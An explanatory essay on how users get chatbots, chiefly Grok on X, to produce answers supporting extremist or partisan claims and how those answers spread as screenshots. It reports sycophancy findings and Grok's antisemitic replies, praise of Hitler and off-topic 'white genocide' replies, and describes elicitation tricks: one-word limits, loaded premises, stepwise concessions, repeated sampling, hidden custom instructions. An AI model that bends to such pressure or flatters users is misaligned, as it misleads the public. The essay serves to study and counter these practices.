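People on X can call on a chatbot in the middle of an argument. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, found that fact-checking requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity there between February and September 2025. According to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a newer version of the study counts 1,555,275 such requests, down from 1.67 million in the original.

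People who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic, but users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats' posts, so Grok's ratings did not simply favor Republicans.

On a sample of 100 posts, professional fact-checkers agreed with Grok 54.5 percent of the time, with Perplexity 57.7 percent and with each other 64 percent. In a newer version of the study, with 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 percent). But because the professionals disagreed on about four posts in ten, a single verdict from either a chatbot or a fact-checker is a poor basis for settling an argument.

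Part of Grok's appeal is speed. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and found that it typically answered in about a minute. X also has Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate each other's, but notes appeared on only 3.3 percent of the posts people asked Grok about, typically more than seven hours after the first request. Indicator reports that participation in Community Notes fell in the three months after Grok's launch on X. People may cite Grok simply because it is available, without having any view on whether machines are biased.

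People often have to take Grok's word, though, because only 30.4 percent of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Wack and Warren also surveyed 1,000 American adults, whose median guess was that Grok rates about half of the claims it checks as true, close to the actual figure of 51.4 percent. This guess might mean that people see Grok as a discerning judge, but half was also the middle option, which someone with no idea might well pick.

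Calling on Grok may also protect people from personal attacks when they correct misinformation. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok, on subjects such as vaccines, election fraud and immigrant crime. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, but none of the Grok corrections had.

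Chance probably doesn't explain such a large gap. If 6 percent of Grok corrections drew attacks, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.94⁵⁰) of containing none. But Caramancion didn't assign people to use Grok, so those who used it may have been more polite to begin with. The Grok group also included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provoking than calling it false. Insults aimed at Grok itself didn't count. The sample also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Grok's own answer may have met that requirement, whereas a human correction needed a reply from somebody else, who might be angry.

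Even if citing Grok protects people from insults, their opponents may not believe its answers. But protection alone would help someone posting race science, who could say that the claim came from the chatbot. Caramancion studied people correcting false claims, so it is only a guess that citing Grok would also protect people promoting them.

### Neutral when it agrees

A particular chatbot's reputation can outweigh any general trust people have in machines. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which chatbot fact-checks improved people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, and not when they knew it came from Perplexity. If people assumed that all machines were impartial, the choice of chatbot shouldn't have mattered.

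Public complaints about AI show the same selectiveness. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Donald Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have warned that it reproduces racial and other biases from human data. Evidence supports some of these complaints, and people can reasonably trust a chatbot on chemistry but distrust it on immigration. They go wrong when they judge its neutrality by whether they like the answer, as Andrew Torba did when he condemned earlier models and then congratulated xAI.

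PsyPost describes two studies of a news chatbot that presented climate conspiracy theories alongside mainstream science. People who believed the theories trusted the chatbot more than other participants did and were more eager to use it. The researchers suspect that believers felt the mainstream media were biased against them and saw equal treatment as fair. If believers in race science react the same way, they may see a chatbot as neutral when it gives hereditarianism equal standing with mainstream genetics, and as censored when it explains why the evidence doesn't support equal standing.

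## How do users get the answer they want?

In *Weirdos are asking Musk's AI about Jewish people*, Covucci describes users of Gettr, a social network popular with the American right, trying to find out what Grok would say about Jews. One asked which race was to blame for white people not having their own homelands, and added "One word only." The same user asked which race controlled American politicians, again in one word. Grok answered "Jews" both times. Covucci chose not to rerun the prompts, so the only evidence of these replies is what the users posted.

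Grok agreed less readily when it could give longer answers. When a user entered the claim that Jews created communism, Grok called it an oversimplification that could promote harmful stereotypes. The user was furious and decided that Jewish communists had programmed Grok. Others kept asking until Grok said its creators were Jewish.

Another question made Grok choose between saving one Jew and saving two billion Christians, and it chose the Jew. These replies make little sense as consistent opinions, since one blames Jews for the world's problems and the other puts a single Jew's life above two billion others. Each reply was probably just the most likely completion of a question that allowed only a one- or two-word answer.

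### One word only

A word limit leaves the chatbot no room for qualifications. The user in the invented example had to crop out the warning, which would not have been necessary with a one-word answer.

Short answers also seem to be worse at correcting falsehoods. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions based on satire and other false material. Telling the models to be brief made 11 of them significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20 percent. The instruction was in the system prompt rather than the user's message, and the models are now old. But *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) also found that answers under 200 characters tended to be less accurate, probably because they left too little space to correct a false claim.

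A one-word limit often doesn't change the answer to a harmless question. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and "oak" made up 94 percent of the answers with the limit and 95 percent without it. When asked to name a painter, the models answered Picasso 59 percent of the time with the limit, but their most common answer without it was Vincent van Gogh, whose name is hard to fit into one word. An accurate answer about the cause of racial IQ gaps also doesn't fit into one word.

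Limiting the length of a model's answer can also make its choices more extreme. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model chose between brands 1,000 times at each of several prices. When the model had to answer in one word, Pampers' share of the choices changed more sharply with its price.

The effect of forcing a choice is harder to predict. The earlier studies reviewed in *GYROval* (2026) disagree on whether it exaggerates a model's leanings or makes its answers more random. In one spot check the paper cites, five of six answers that GPT-4 wrote freely were balanced. A forced choice rules out balanced answers, as did the four-point scale without a midpoint that researchers used to ask GPT-4o about the value of lives.

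### Loaded questions

A question can also contain a claim that the chatbot seems to accept by answering. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) built such questions with verbs like "find out". If someone asks whether the voters found out that a party wants to abolish the euro, both "yes" and "no" imply that the party wants to abolish it. To reject that claim, the chatbot has to object to the question itself, which it can't do if it is limited to yes or no. In July 2025, a Grok user similarly asked which historical figure was "best suited to deal with this problem", meaning Jews, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

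A single loaded term can change a chatbot's answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Both questions in a pair asked the same thing, but they used the vocabulary of opposite political sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models.

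These averages combine formats with different reversal rates. Open-weight models reversed themselves in 24.0 percent of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8 percent of free-text pairs, so loaded terms had more influence when the models couldn't explain their answers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed itself in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent.

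Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested questions with political premises, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Opposite premises moved the answers apart by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. The effect of premises was larger in free text for eight of the ten models, so letting models answer freely doesn't prevent every framing effect. Part of the shift may be reasonable, since a model can agree that immigration helps the economy without changing its view of immigration policy.

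None of the ten topics was race and intelligence. Immigration, the closest, showed the smallest effect of loaded terms, at 0.28 points.

When a chatbot retrieves sources, a loaded question can also change which ones it finds. *Talking Points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, examined how four chatbots answered questions about the war in Ukraine. Some questions were neutral and others were biased or malicious, such as a request for sources on Ukrainian refugees "plotting terrorist attacks". Almost a quarter of the malicious questions led to answers citing sources linked to the Kremlin, compared with just over 10 percent of the neutral ones (Mediaconnect, *Talking Points*). Euronews (2025) reports that the difference was clearest in ChatGPT, which gave three times as many Russian sources for the biased or malicious questions as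 for the neutral ones. A user who asks about race in the vocabulary of the human biodiversity movement might get the movement's own websites in the same way, though the study did not test this.

### Telling the chatbot what to think

Sycophancy makes a chatbot more likely to give the answer a user obviously wants. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to questions (such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta) with responses to statements making the same claim. Sycophancy scores were close to zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for statements. They rose further when the user sounded more certain or wrote "I believe" instead of "the user believes". Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering lowered the scores more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

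*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) also found that six models became more sycophantic as the user's wording expressed more commitment. A much larger test, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), complicates this finding. It asked 106 models about personal decisions between two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers. The models agreed 48 percent of the time with "Is Luna the better choice?", 41 percent with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68 percent with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"

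Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", while many newer ones agreed less. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. For many newer models, the effect of a user's preference seems to depend on how the user states it.

Most of these tests used matters of taste or debatable questions, where agreeing with the user does little harm. *Phare* is closer to race science because it tested false claims, including pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Le Jeune and colleagues found that ten of the 17 models became worse, by up to 15 percent, at debunking a claim when the user sounded confident. Newer models may do better. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and all the models were less sycophantic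 on medical topics than on hobbies.

The rate of sycophancy in ordinary use also varies by subject. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality.

Users can also tell the chatbot who they are. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models invented user biographies, then asked them ordinary survey questions. The models' answers moved towards the user's stated politics. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

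Users can also give the chatbot a persona. People on X have asked Grok to answer politicians in the style of Donald Trump, and nobody would mistake the answers for Grok's own opinion unless someone removed the request. Users can change an answer's tone without assigning a persona, too. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok swore back at people who swore at it.

### One concession at a time

A user who can't get a chatbot to state a conclusion directly can ask about its premises one at a time. The user might have it confirm that IQ is heritable within populations, then that average scores differ between racial groups, then that gene frequencies differ too. All three are true, so the chatbot should say yes each time. The user then asks whether genes cause the gap, as if that followed. If the chatbot explains why it doesn't follow, it can look evasive after three plain answers, and the user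 can still post those answers as though they proved the conclusion.

Mei and colleagues saw a simple version of this on X. A user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to the people mentioned in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. The explanation of a harmless proverb became the first step in an accusation of guilt by association.

Users can also pressure a model into changing a correct answer. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites an older finding that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers 46 percent of the time and reduced their overall performance by 17 percent. The history of a conversation can also affect a model's answers, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). But a model that never changed its answers when questioned would fail to correct its mistakes when users were right.

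### What people ask of Grok

The best evidence of how people get the answers they want from a chatbot in public is *Grok in the Wild*. Mei and colleagues sampled about 500 conversations a day, taking more from busier hours. They read samples to work out what users wanted and what role Grok played, then had Google's Gemini classify all 41,735 interactions. On a test set, Gemini's role labels agreed with the researchers' at 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

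Users wanted support for an argument in 18.9 percent of interactions, or about 7,900. The researchers also assigned each interaction a single role, and Grok was an Advocate in 19.4 percent. Typical requests began with phrases like "isn't it the case that". Some users gave Grok a link to help it make their case, and others built up an argument over several replies.

Grok was a Truth Arbiter in another 11.2 percent, where people asked it to settle what was true. Many of these requests concerned racism, xenophobia or misogyny. For example, users asked whether there was a "white genocide" in South Africa and how far colonialism had harmed Africans. In 5 percent it was a Stooge, meaning users attacked it as a tool of Elon Musk, the left or the mainstream media. Some accused X of censoring Grok when Grok wouldn't entertain certain views, often related to antisemitism.

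The Advocate role was most common among users whose profiles suggested an interest in political conflict (31.4 percent) or in patriotism and conservatism (30.5 percent). These are ordinary political interests, and the study didn't identify extremists. The researchers also found it hard to tell whether users wanted information or material to use in an argument, even when they could read the conversation.

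Grok often didn't give users the answer they wanted. Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy, and found that it frequently defended its answers with phrases like "I stand by the facts". In 12.2 percent of interactions its role was Adversary, usually because it had disagreed with someone. This is good evidence that Grok doesn't simply tell everyone what they want to hear, but the researchers judged sycophancy by reading conversations and didn't measure its rate. Grok also apologised and changed its answer when it concluded that it had relied on a biased source, which could be genuine correction in some conversations and giving in to the user in others.

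Parikh's results are less favorable to Grok. Adding "right?" raised agreement by 5 points in Grok 4.20 and 11 in Grok 4.3. It lowered agreement by only 3 points in Grok 4.7, compared with over 30 in several Claude models. However, Parikh's test involved cat names rather than political disputes, and the two studies used different versions of Grok.

### Trying again

Users can get screenshots that support their movement even from a chatbot that usually sticks to its answers, because they can ask repeatedly and post only the reply they want. The earlier calculation for a reply that comes up one time in ten also works for rarer replies. If each attempt has probability p of producing an endorsement, the chance of at least one in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5 percent, the chance of at least one endorsement in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

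| Chatbot endorses the claim | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% of the time | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% of the time | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column also applies if 100 people each ask once and only those who like the reply post it. The posters may all be honest about what they saw, but people scrolling past will see only the endorsements.

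A user can ask a chatbot the same question many times and post only an answer that endorses their claim. Readers usually can't tell how many attempts there were, so a screenshot is weak evidence of how often the chatbot endorses the claim. Suppose one chatbot endorses it half the time and another only 5 percent of the time. If a user asks once, the first chatbot is ten times likelier to give an endorsement (0.50 / 0.05). If the user is willing to ask 20 times, the first is almost certain to give at least one endorsement and the second has a 64 percent chance, so the first is only about 1.6 times likelier to produce the screenshot.

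The formula assumes that attempts are independent. This is roughly true of new conversations with the same wording, but within one conversation, earlier replies influence later ones. Repeating a question also helps less when a model's answers rarely vary. In the multiple-choice tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, most models were highly consistent across five runs. With such a model, users are more likely to get the answer they want by changing the question or switching chatbots.

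A harmless experiment shows how much the choice of chatbot can matter. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, four times each, and 41 percent of the answers were "serendipity". If every model had been equally likely to choose it, about 39 of the 44 should have said it at least once (44 × (1 − 0.59⁴) ≈ 38.7), but only 27 did. Some models evidently choose the word often while others hardly use it, so somebody who wanted a particular word could try several chatbots until one gave it, then write "even the AI admits" without mentioning the others.

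### What a fair test would report

People who oppose extremists can use all these methods too. Mei and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asked Grok for the names of anti-vaccine advocates who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time. Even if every name was right, a list of deaths can't show how likely anti-vaccine advocates were to die, because it leaves out everyone who survived. An anti-racism group could also ask a chatbot 20 loaded questions and publish only the one racist reply. That reply would be worth investigating as a failure, but it wouldn't show how the chatbot usually answers.

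A fair test would report the exact prompts, the complete replies, the model's version, the date, whether the model could search the web, and the number of attempts. It would count every result, including refusals. The Anti-Defamation League's AI Index does some of this. ADL researchers ran more than 25,000 interactions in five formats, tried to imitate average users rather than bad actors, and warned that the results captured "a moment in time". The format mattered because Grok, according to Tom's Guide, was weak at keeping track of context in longer conversations.

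The test should also ask the question in neutral terms and in terms loaded towards each side. The neutral question needs careful wording because it sets the baseline. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?" instead of "Is Luna the better choice?", agreement rose from 48 to 71 percent. Measured against this higher baseline, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points instead of 7. A tester could therefore make the same models look more or less resistant by changing only the comparison, so the report should give the rate for each wording as well as the difference.

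Twenty attempts are still too few for a precise figure. If one attempt in 20 produces an endorsement, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Estimating a rate of 5 percent to within 2 points either way would take roughly 450 attempts (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02²). Software can send the questions, and Parikh's test cost about a dollar per model.

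## How do captured answers spread?

Migliarini and colleagues reproduce an argument on X about whether the Quran or the Hindu scriptures are more scientific. One user posted an image that apparently showed ChatGPT choosing Islam. Grok, which the users had tagged, then gave reasons for that choice, such as a verse that some people read as describing the expansion of the universe. Its reply described the question as a tough call but added that the "Quran's clarity might edge it out here". The reply did not mention the prompt that had made ChatGPT choose.

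There is no sign that either user is an extremist. But an answer from one company's chatbot had been used as evidence on another company's platform, and a second chatbot had backed it up. *When AI Echoes Hate* (2025), by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, suggests that some X users ask Grok leading questions to get inflammatory replies they can share.

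### What each step removes

When Grok replies publicly on X, the question is normally right above the answer, and anyone can scroll up to read the rest of the thread. In a private chat, only the user can see the question and the earlier messages. The system prompt is usually hidden in both cases.

The next step is usually a screenshot, and most reasons for taking one are innocent. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026), in *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, point out that a link to an X post shows very little when shared on Facebook, while a screenshot shows the whole post. A screenshot also survives if the original poster deletes or edits the post, and it lets people combine several posts in one picture. But links in a screenshot don't work, so readers can't click on the chatbot's sources to check them, and the model's version is often missing.

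Cropping can then remove the question and the qualifications. In another exchange from Migliarini and colleagues' data, a user asked Grok how a cartoon character would handle "jewish subversion" once she became queen. Grok answered that she would tackle "any subversion" with bravery, then objected that the user's phrase was conspiracy talk that clashed with the show. Cropping the exchange to the question and the first sentence of the answer would make Grok seem to have accepted the premise. There is no sign that anyone did this.

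The chatbot's name can also disappear. Gab's own chatbot, Arya, has also operated on X, according to FCAS (an earlier name of the same campaign group). Andrew Torba advertises Arya's right-wing leanings as a "foundational feature". If a user crops out Arya's name and writes "Even the AI admits", readers can't tell that the answer came from a chatbot that Gab built to lean right.

When the question is missing from a screenshot, readers have little besides the caption to tell them what they are looking at. People also mark up the screenshots. Zaki and colleagues show one in which somebody had circled a single word and pointed a red arrow at it.

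Reposting takes the image further from its source. Zaki and colleagues found a Facebook account that had shared a screenshot of an Instagram post, which was a screenshot of a tweet. To check the tweet, a reader would have had to search back through two other platforms. The original poster also isn't notified when someone shares a screenshot, and so may miss the chance to correct a misleading crop.

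The image's date may also be missing by the time somebody reuses it in a later argument. An answer from a model withdrawn years ago can then pass for a current answer from "AI". People also combine several screenshots to make a stronger case. Answers from three chatbots supporting the same claim look like independent confirmation, but the person who combined them may have left out answers from five others that contradicted it.

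### What a shared link would keep

Users can avoid most of this loss by sharing a conversation as a link, which ChatGPT and Claude both allow. The table compares a cropped screenshot with links shared from personal accounts, which OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describe.

| | Cropped screenshot | ChatGPT link | Claude link |
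|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | Only if the poster keeps it | Yes, unless the user shares a single response | Yes |
| Earlier turns | Usually missing | Yes, unless the user shares a single response | Yes |
| Files the user attached | Missing | Sometimes | No |
| Attempts in other conversations | Missing | No | No |
| Survives if the user withdraws it | Yes | No | No |

A shared link is much better evidence than a screenshot, but it can still hide instructions that shaped the answer. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to all their chats, up to 1,500 characters long on a free account and 5,000 on some paid ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says that people who open a shared link don't see them. A user could therefore tell ChatGPT to answer every question about race as a committed hereditarian would, then ask a neutral question and share the link. If ChatGPT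 followed the instruction, readers would see the neutral question and a hereditarian answer, but not the instruction.

Claude's shared links have a similar gap because they omit attached files. If a user attaches a race-science paper and asks Claude what the evidence shows, the link includes the answer but not the paper. Neither company says that a shared conversation includes the model's version or the system prompt.

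### What people ask Grok in public

Private chats leave no public trace, so most of what researchers know about the audience for chatbot answers comes from Grok's replies on X. The largest collection that records how people responded to those replies is GrokSet, which Migliarini and colleagues assembled from posts made between March and early October 2025. It contains 1,098,394 posts by 241,386 users in 182,707 threads. The researchers searched for Grok's replies in six-hour windows, usually taking up to 300 conversations from each, then traced each reply back through the posts that led to it. Threads most often had three posts, enough for an original post, a request and Grok's answer, but the longest had about 4,000.

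Software sorted the threads into 1,112 topics. The ten largest included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, relations between Turks and Kurds, vaccine safety and racial disparities. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that users often treat Grok as an authority that can settle polarised disputes. One user asked it to choose between three Nigerian presidential candidates strictly on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok chose Peter Obi by a "narrow edge". The next user wrote that anyone who couldn't appreciate "this" was an enemy of the nation and should be treated as one.

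Topics alone can't show how often this happens, because users in a thread about vaccines may ask Grok for a verdict, an explanation or a joke. Other studies suggest that a substantial minority of Grok's exchanges involve arbitration. Bobek and colleagues found that users asked for information in 36.6 percent of prompts, about twice as often as they asked Grok to verify a claim. Politics came up in 38.0 percent of the exchanges and entertainment in 35.5 percent. Mei and colleagues classified Grok as a Truth Arbiter in only 11.2 percent of interactions. None of these studies separates extremists from other users.

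Migliarini and colleagues also checked Grok's replies with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxic language. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09 percent. Of these, 150 were obscene, 117 were generally toxic, 63 were insults and 36 were sexually explicit. It found no threats or identity attacks. Three annotators read all the flagged replies and found that users had commonly either sworn at Grok first or asked it to play a character. One user, for example, asked Grok to translate a message about deadly rains in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words.

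These results are good evidence that Grok seldom swore or threatened people, but weak evidence about extremist content. A calm sentence claiming that genes make one race less intelligent than another contains no obscenity or threat, so Detoxify could easily miss it. The annotators read only what Detoxify had flagged, so they couldn't find what it had missed.

The period also includes July 2025, when Grok publicly praised Hitler, yet the count of identity attacks is zero. One likely reason is that xAI deleted posts. Burke (2025) reports in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that the company was already removing "inappropriate posts" on 9 July. Migliarini and colleagues warn that such removals make their toxicity rate a lower bound. They had also roughly halved their sampling that month while testing changes to their software.

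### Liked less, quoted as often

GrokSet also records how people reacted to Grok's posts and to human posts in the same threads. The averages below leave out the post that started each thread, which usually gets far more attention than the replies.

| Average per post | Human posts | Grok's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |
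| Bookmarks | 2.54 | 2.19 |

A few very popular threads can distort such averages, so the researchers also compared posts within each thread, using this model:

log(count + 1) = baseline + β × (1 if Grok wrote the post, otherwise 0) + thread effect + error

Grok's posts scored 8.3 percent lower on likes than human posts in the same thread (β = −0.087; e^(−0.087) ≈ 0.917) and 37.5 percent lower on replies (β = −0.470). These percentages strictly apply to the count plus one.

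The gap in replies may come largely from how the researchers collected the threads. They started from a Grok reply and worked backwards, so every human post had at least one reply, while the Grok post at the end could have none. The model counts a post with one reply as 2 and a post with none as 1, which is 50 percent less. The method could therefore produce a gap of 37.5 percent even if people answered Grok as readily as they answered each other. The gap in likes doesn't have this problem, but it is small.

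Quotes, which on X are reposts with a comment, show no such gap. On average, people quoted Grok's posts slightly more often than human ones. The margins of error overlap (0.60 to 0.76 for Grok and 0.48 to 0.62 for humans), and the researchers didn't report a comparison of quotes within threads, so the safest reading is that people quoted both about equally often.

People quote Grok's posts as often as other posts but like them less. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok gets fewer likes and replies because it has no social identity and writes in a neutral tone. If so, the same qualities could make its posts more useful to quote. A like is partly a friendly gesture to the author, which is pointless when the author is a chatbot. A quote shows the post to the user's own followers, and a neutral tone can make it look like better evidence to them. But this is a guess, because the counts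 don't show why people quoted the posts, and some were probably making fun of Grok.

### Most replies reach almost nobody

Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Nearly 80 percent of the requests in their sample were replies in existing threads, where casual readers are unlikely to see them. Mei and colleagues also found little engagement.

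A median of zero likes is compatible with GrokSet's average of 38.8. For example, if ten replies in a thousand get 3,880 likes each and the rest get none, the median is zero and the average is 38.8. The samples also differ, and Migliarini and colleagues say theirs may favour busy or controversial threads. Most of Grok's errors can't spread widely because so few people see them, although a Substack essay that shares the title *@Grok Is This True?* with the fact-checking study warns that they "cascade".

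A few replies do reach a large audience. One of Grok's posts praising Hitler had about 50,000 views before it was deleted, according to Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. That is more than a thousand times the median view count that Bobek and colleagues found. The Public's Radio reports that a user prompted this answer in the comments under one of Torba's posts, so it was more likely than most to reach people who would welcome it.

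If Grok's public replies influence many people, it must be mainly through the few that someone shares with a bigger audience. These studies can't measure how often that happens, because they count reactions to the original reply. If a million people see a screenshot of a reply on Telegram, the reply's view count on X stays the same.

### Deleted answers

Screenshots of a chatbot's post can keep spreading after the company deletes it. In July 2025 OHPI saw images of Grok's antisemitic posts circulating on other social media after xAI had taken the originals down. Some were obvious parodies, but OHPI also observed white supremacists treating Grok's comments as "a revelation of truth". OHPI, which monitors hate professionally, gave no figures for how many white supremacists reacted this way.

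Most of the people spreading these screenshots may have been appalled by them. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate analysed posts on X from the days after the outburst and found that disgust was the main emotion, followed by fear. Share counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people agree with a screenshot. But someone who shares one in disgust also shows it to any followers who might like it.

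Deletion was still reasonable, since it stopped new readers from finding the posts on X, but it left everyone else dependent on screenshots. *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, a news report carried by Value the Markets, had to cite screenshots as evidence that Grok appeared to have praised Hitler. The far-right users in Koblentz-Stenzler's study treated a chatbot's refusal as proof of censorship, and people who already do so can say the same about a deletion.

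### Fakes and how to check them

Deletions also help forgers, because a missing original no longer looks suspicious. Faking a chatbot's answer takes little skill. Anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser before taking a screenshot, or tell a chatbot to repeat a sentence and then crop out the instruction. Image generators make it even easier. Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News* describes a test by the German newsroom CORRECTIV in which ChatGPT produced a fake screenshot of a news article, including the browser window.

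Fake screenshots of ordinary posts have already done harm. Zaki and colleagues describe one in which a Florida doctor seemed to say she wouldn't regret her COVID-19 vaccine even if it killed her. She had never posted it, but strangers harassed her over it. People who share such images often believe they are real, so a fake can spread widely after only one person has lied.

Nobody seems to have counted how many chatbot screenshots are fake. People may have little reason to forge them, since asking a chatbot repeatedly will often produce a real endorsement. A genuine screenshot obtained that way can mislead people as badly as a fake, and it will pass any test of authenticity.

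The best way to check a screenshot of a public Grok reply is to look for the original on X and then in web archives. *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* (2024) uses this method for ordinary posts. Failing to find the original is some evidence against the screenshot, although the post may have disappeared before an archive saved it. For a private chat, it is almost no evidence, because a genuine conversation would normally leave no public copy.

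The same paper cites an automated system that detected tampered and impersonated tweets with 83.33 percent accuracy. That isn't accurate enough to establish whether a particular screenshot is fake. If one screenshot in 20 were fake and the system were equally accurate on real and fake ones, about four out of five screenshots it flagged would be genuine. The system also relied on Twitter's public data service, which closed in 2023.

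Asking the chatbot the same question again proves little about whether a screenshot is genuine. If the chatbot gives the answer in the screenshot 5 percent of the time, a single new attempt will fail to reproduce it 95 percent of the time. The model may also have changed since. It is better to ask for a link to the full conversation, which should open on the chatbot company's own website. People may have good reasons to refuse, such as private details elsewhere in the chat, but without the link readers have no reason to treat the screenshot as strong evidence.

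### Little evidence from extremist forums

Direct evidence of how extremists circulate chatbot answers is scarce. No published study appears to count such answers on Telegram, Gab or 4chan, or to follow one from a chatbot to any of those places. In the closest work, monitoring from 2023, Koblentz-Stenzler found users sharing the results of their "research" on ChatGPT but gave no counts.

The closest study of a forum covers AI-generated images rather than chatbot answers. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) collected about 900 images from April to July 2024 and identified 66 unique images as AI-generated. Of these, 19 had racist elements, 19 were antisemitic and 6 used Nazi imagery. These figures can't describe 4chan as a whole, because over 800 of the 900 images came from a Twitter account known for posting 4chan's AI images, and only about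 100 came from 4chan itself, in threads about "memetic warfare". The images also work differently from captured answers, since an antisemitic cartoon is propaganda whoever made it and doesn't depend on anyone believing that the image generator was impartial.

404 Media reported that Rinaldo Nazzaro, a neo-Nazi leader, recommended an uncensored AI tool to his followers on Gab and Telegram. He suggested that they use its answers themselves, not that they cite them to others. He has few followers on either platform, and the posts got little engagement.

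The scarcity of studies doesn't mean that extremists rarely share chatbot answers. Carlson's count of race-science charts on 4chan shows that researchers can follow one image there for years. Gaba and De Cristofaro matched images between 4chan and the Twitter account using perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking images similar codes. Researchers could use it to look for copies of a known chatbot screenshot, although heavy cropping might defeat it. But a large archive of old 4chan threads blocked Gaba and De Cristofaro's software, and private Telegram groups are even harder to study.

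## What happened when chatbots produced extremist claims in public?

Most of the well-documented cases involve Grok, partly because it answers in public on X, where reporters can read its replies. If another chatbot made the same claims in a private conversation, nobody else would know unless the user posted them. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether Grok makes extremist claims more often than other chatbots.

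### "White genocide" under a puppy photo

On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast asked Grok about a player's statistics. 404 Media reports that Grok gave a number and then began discussing attacks on white farmers in South Africa. For several hours it brought up the attacks in replies to posts on many subjects. The topic is tied to "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that non-white people are exterminating white people. Its believers often blame Jews.

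Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* describes a test in which a reporter replied "@grok is this true?" to a comedy writer's picture of a puppy. Grok answered that the claim of a white genocide was "highly contested", gave arguments for and against it, and concluded that "the truth here remains unclear." It answered two other test questions normally.

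On 14 May, Grok told a user who had asked about a dog that it was unclear whether the white genocide theory was true. This answer didn't endorse it, but made the theory sound much more credible than the evidence allows. The same day, Grok told a user who asked about Elon Musk's claims of white genocide that there was still no credible evidence for them. It had told the same user in March that no trustworthy source supported the claims.

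Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, guessed the cause the same day. He told 404 Media that changing a model's answers through training is slow and would normally affect only relevant questions. Since Grok's replies didn't address what people had asked, he thought somebody had probably added text about South Africa to its instructions.

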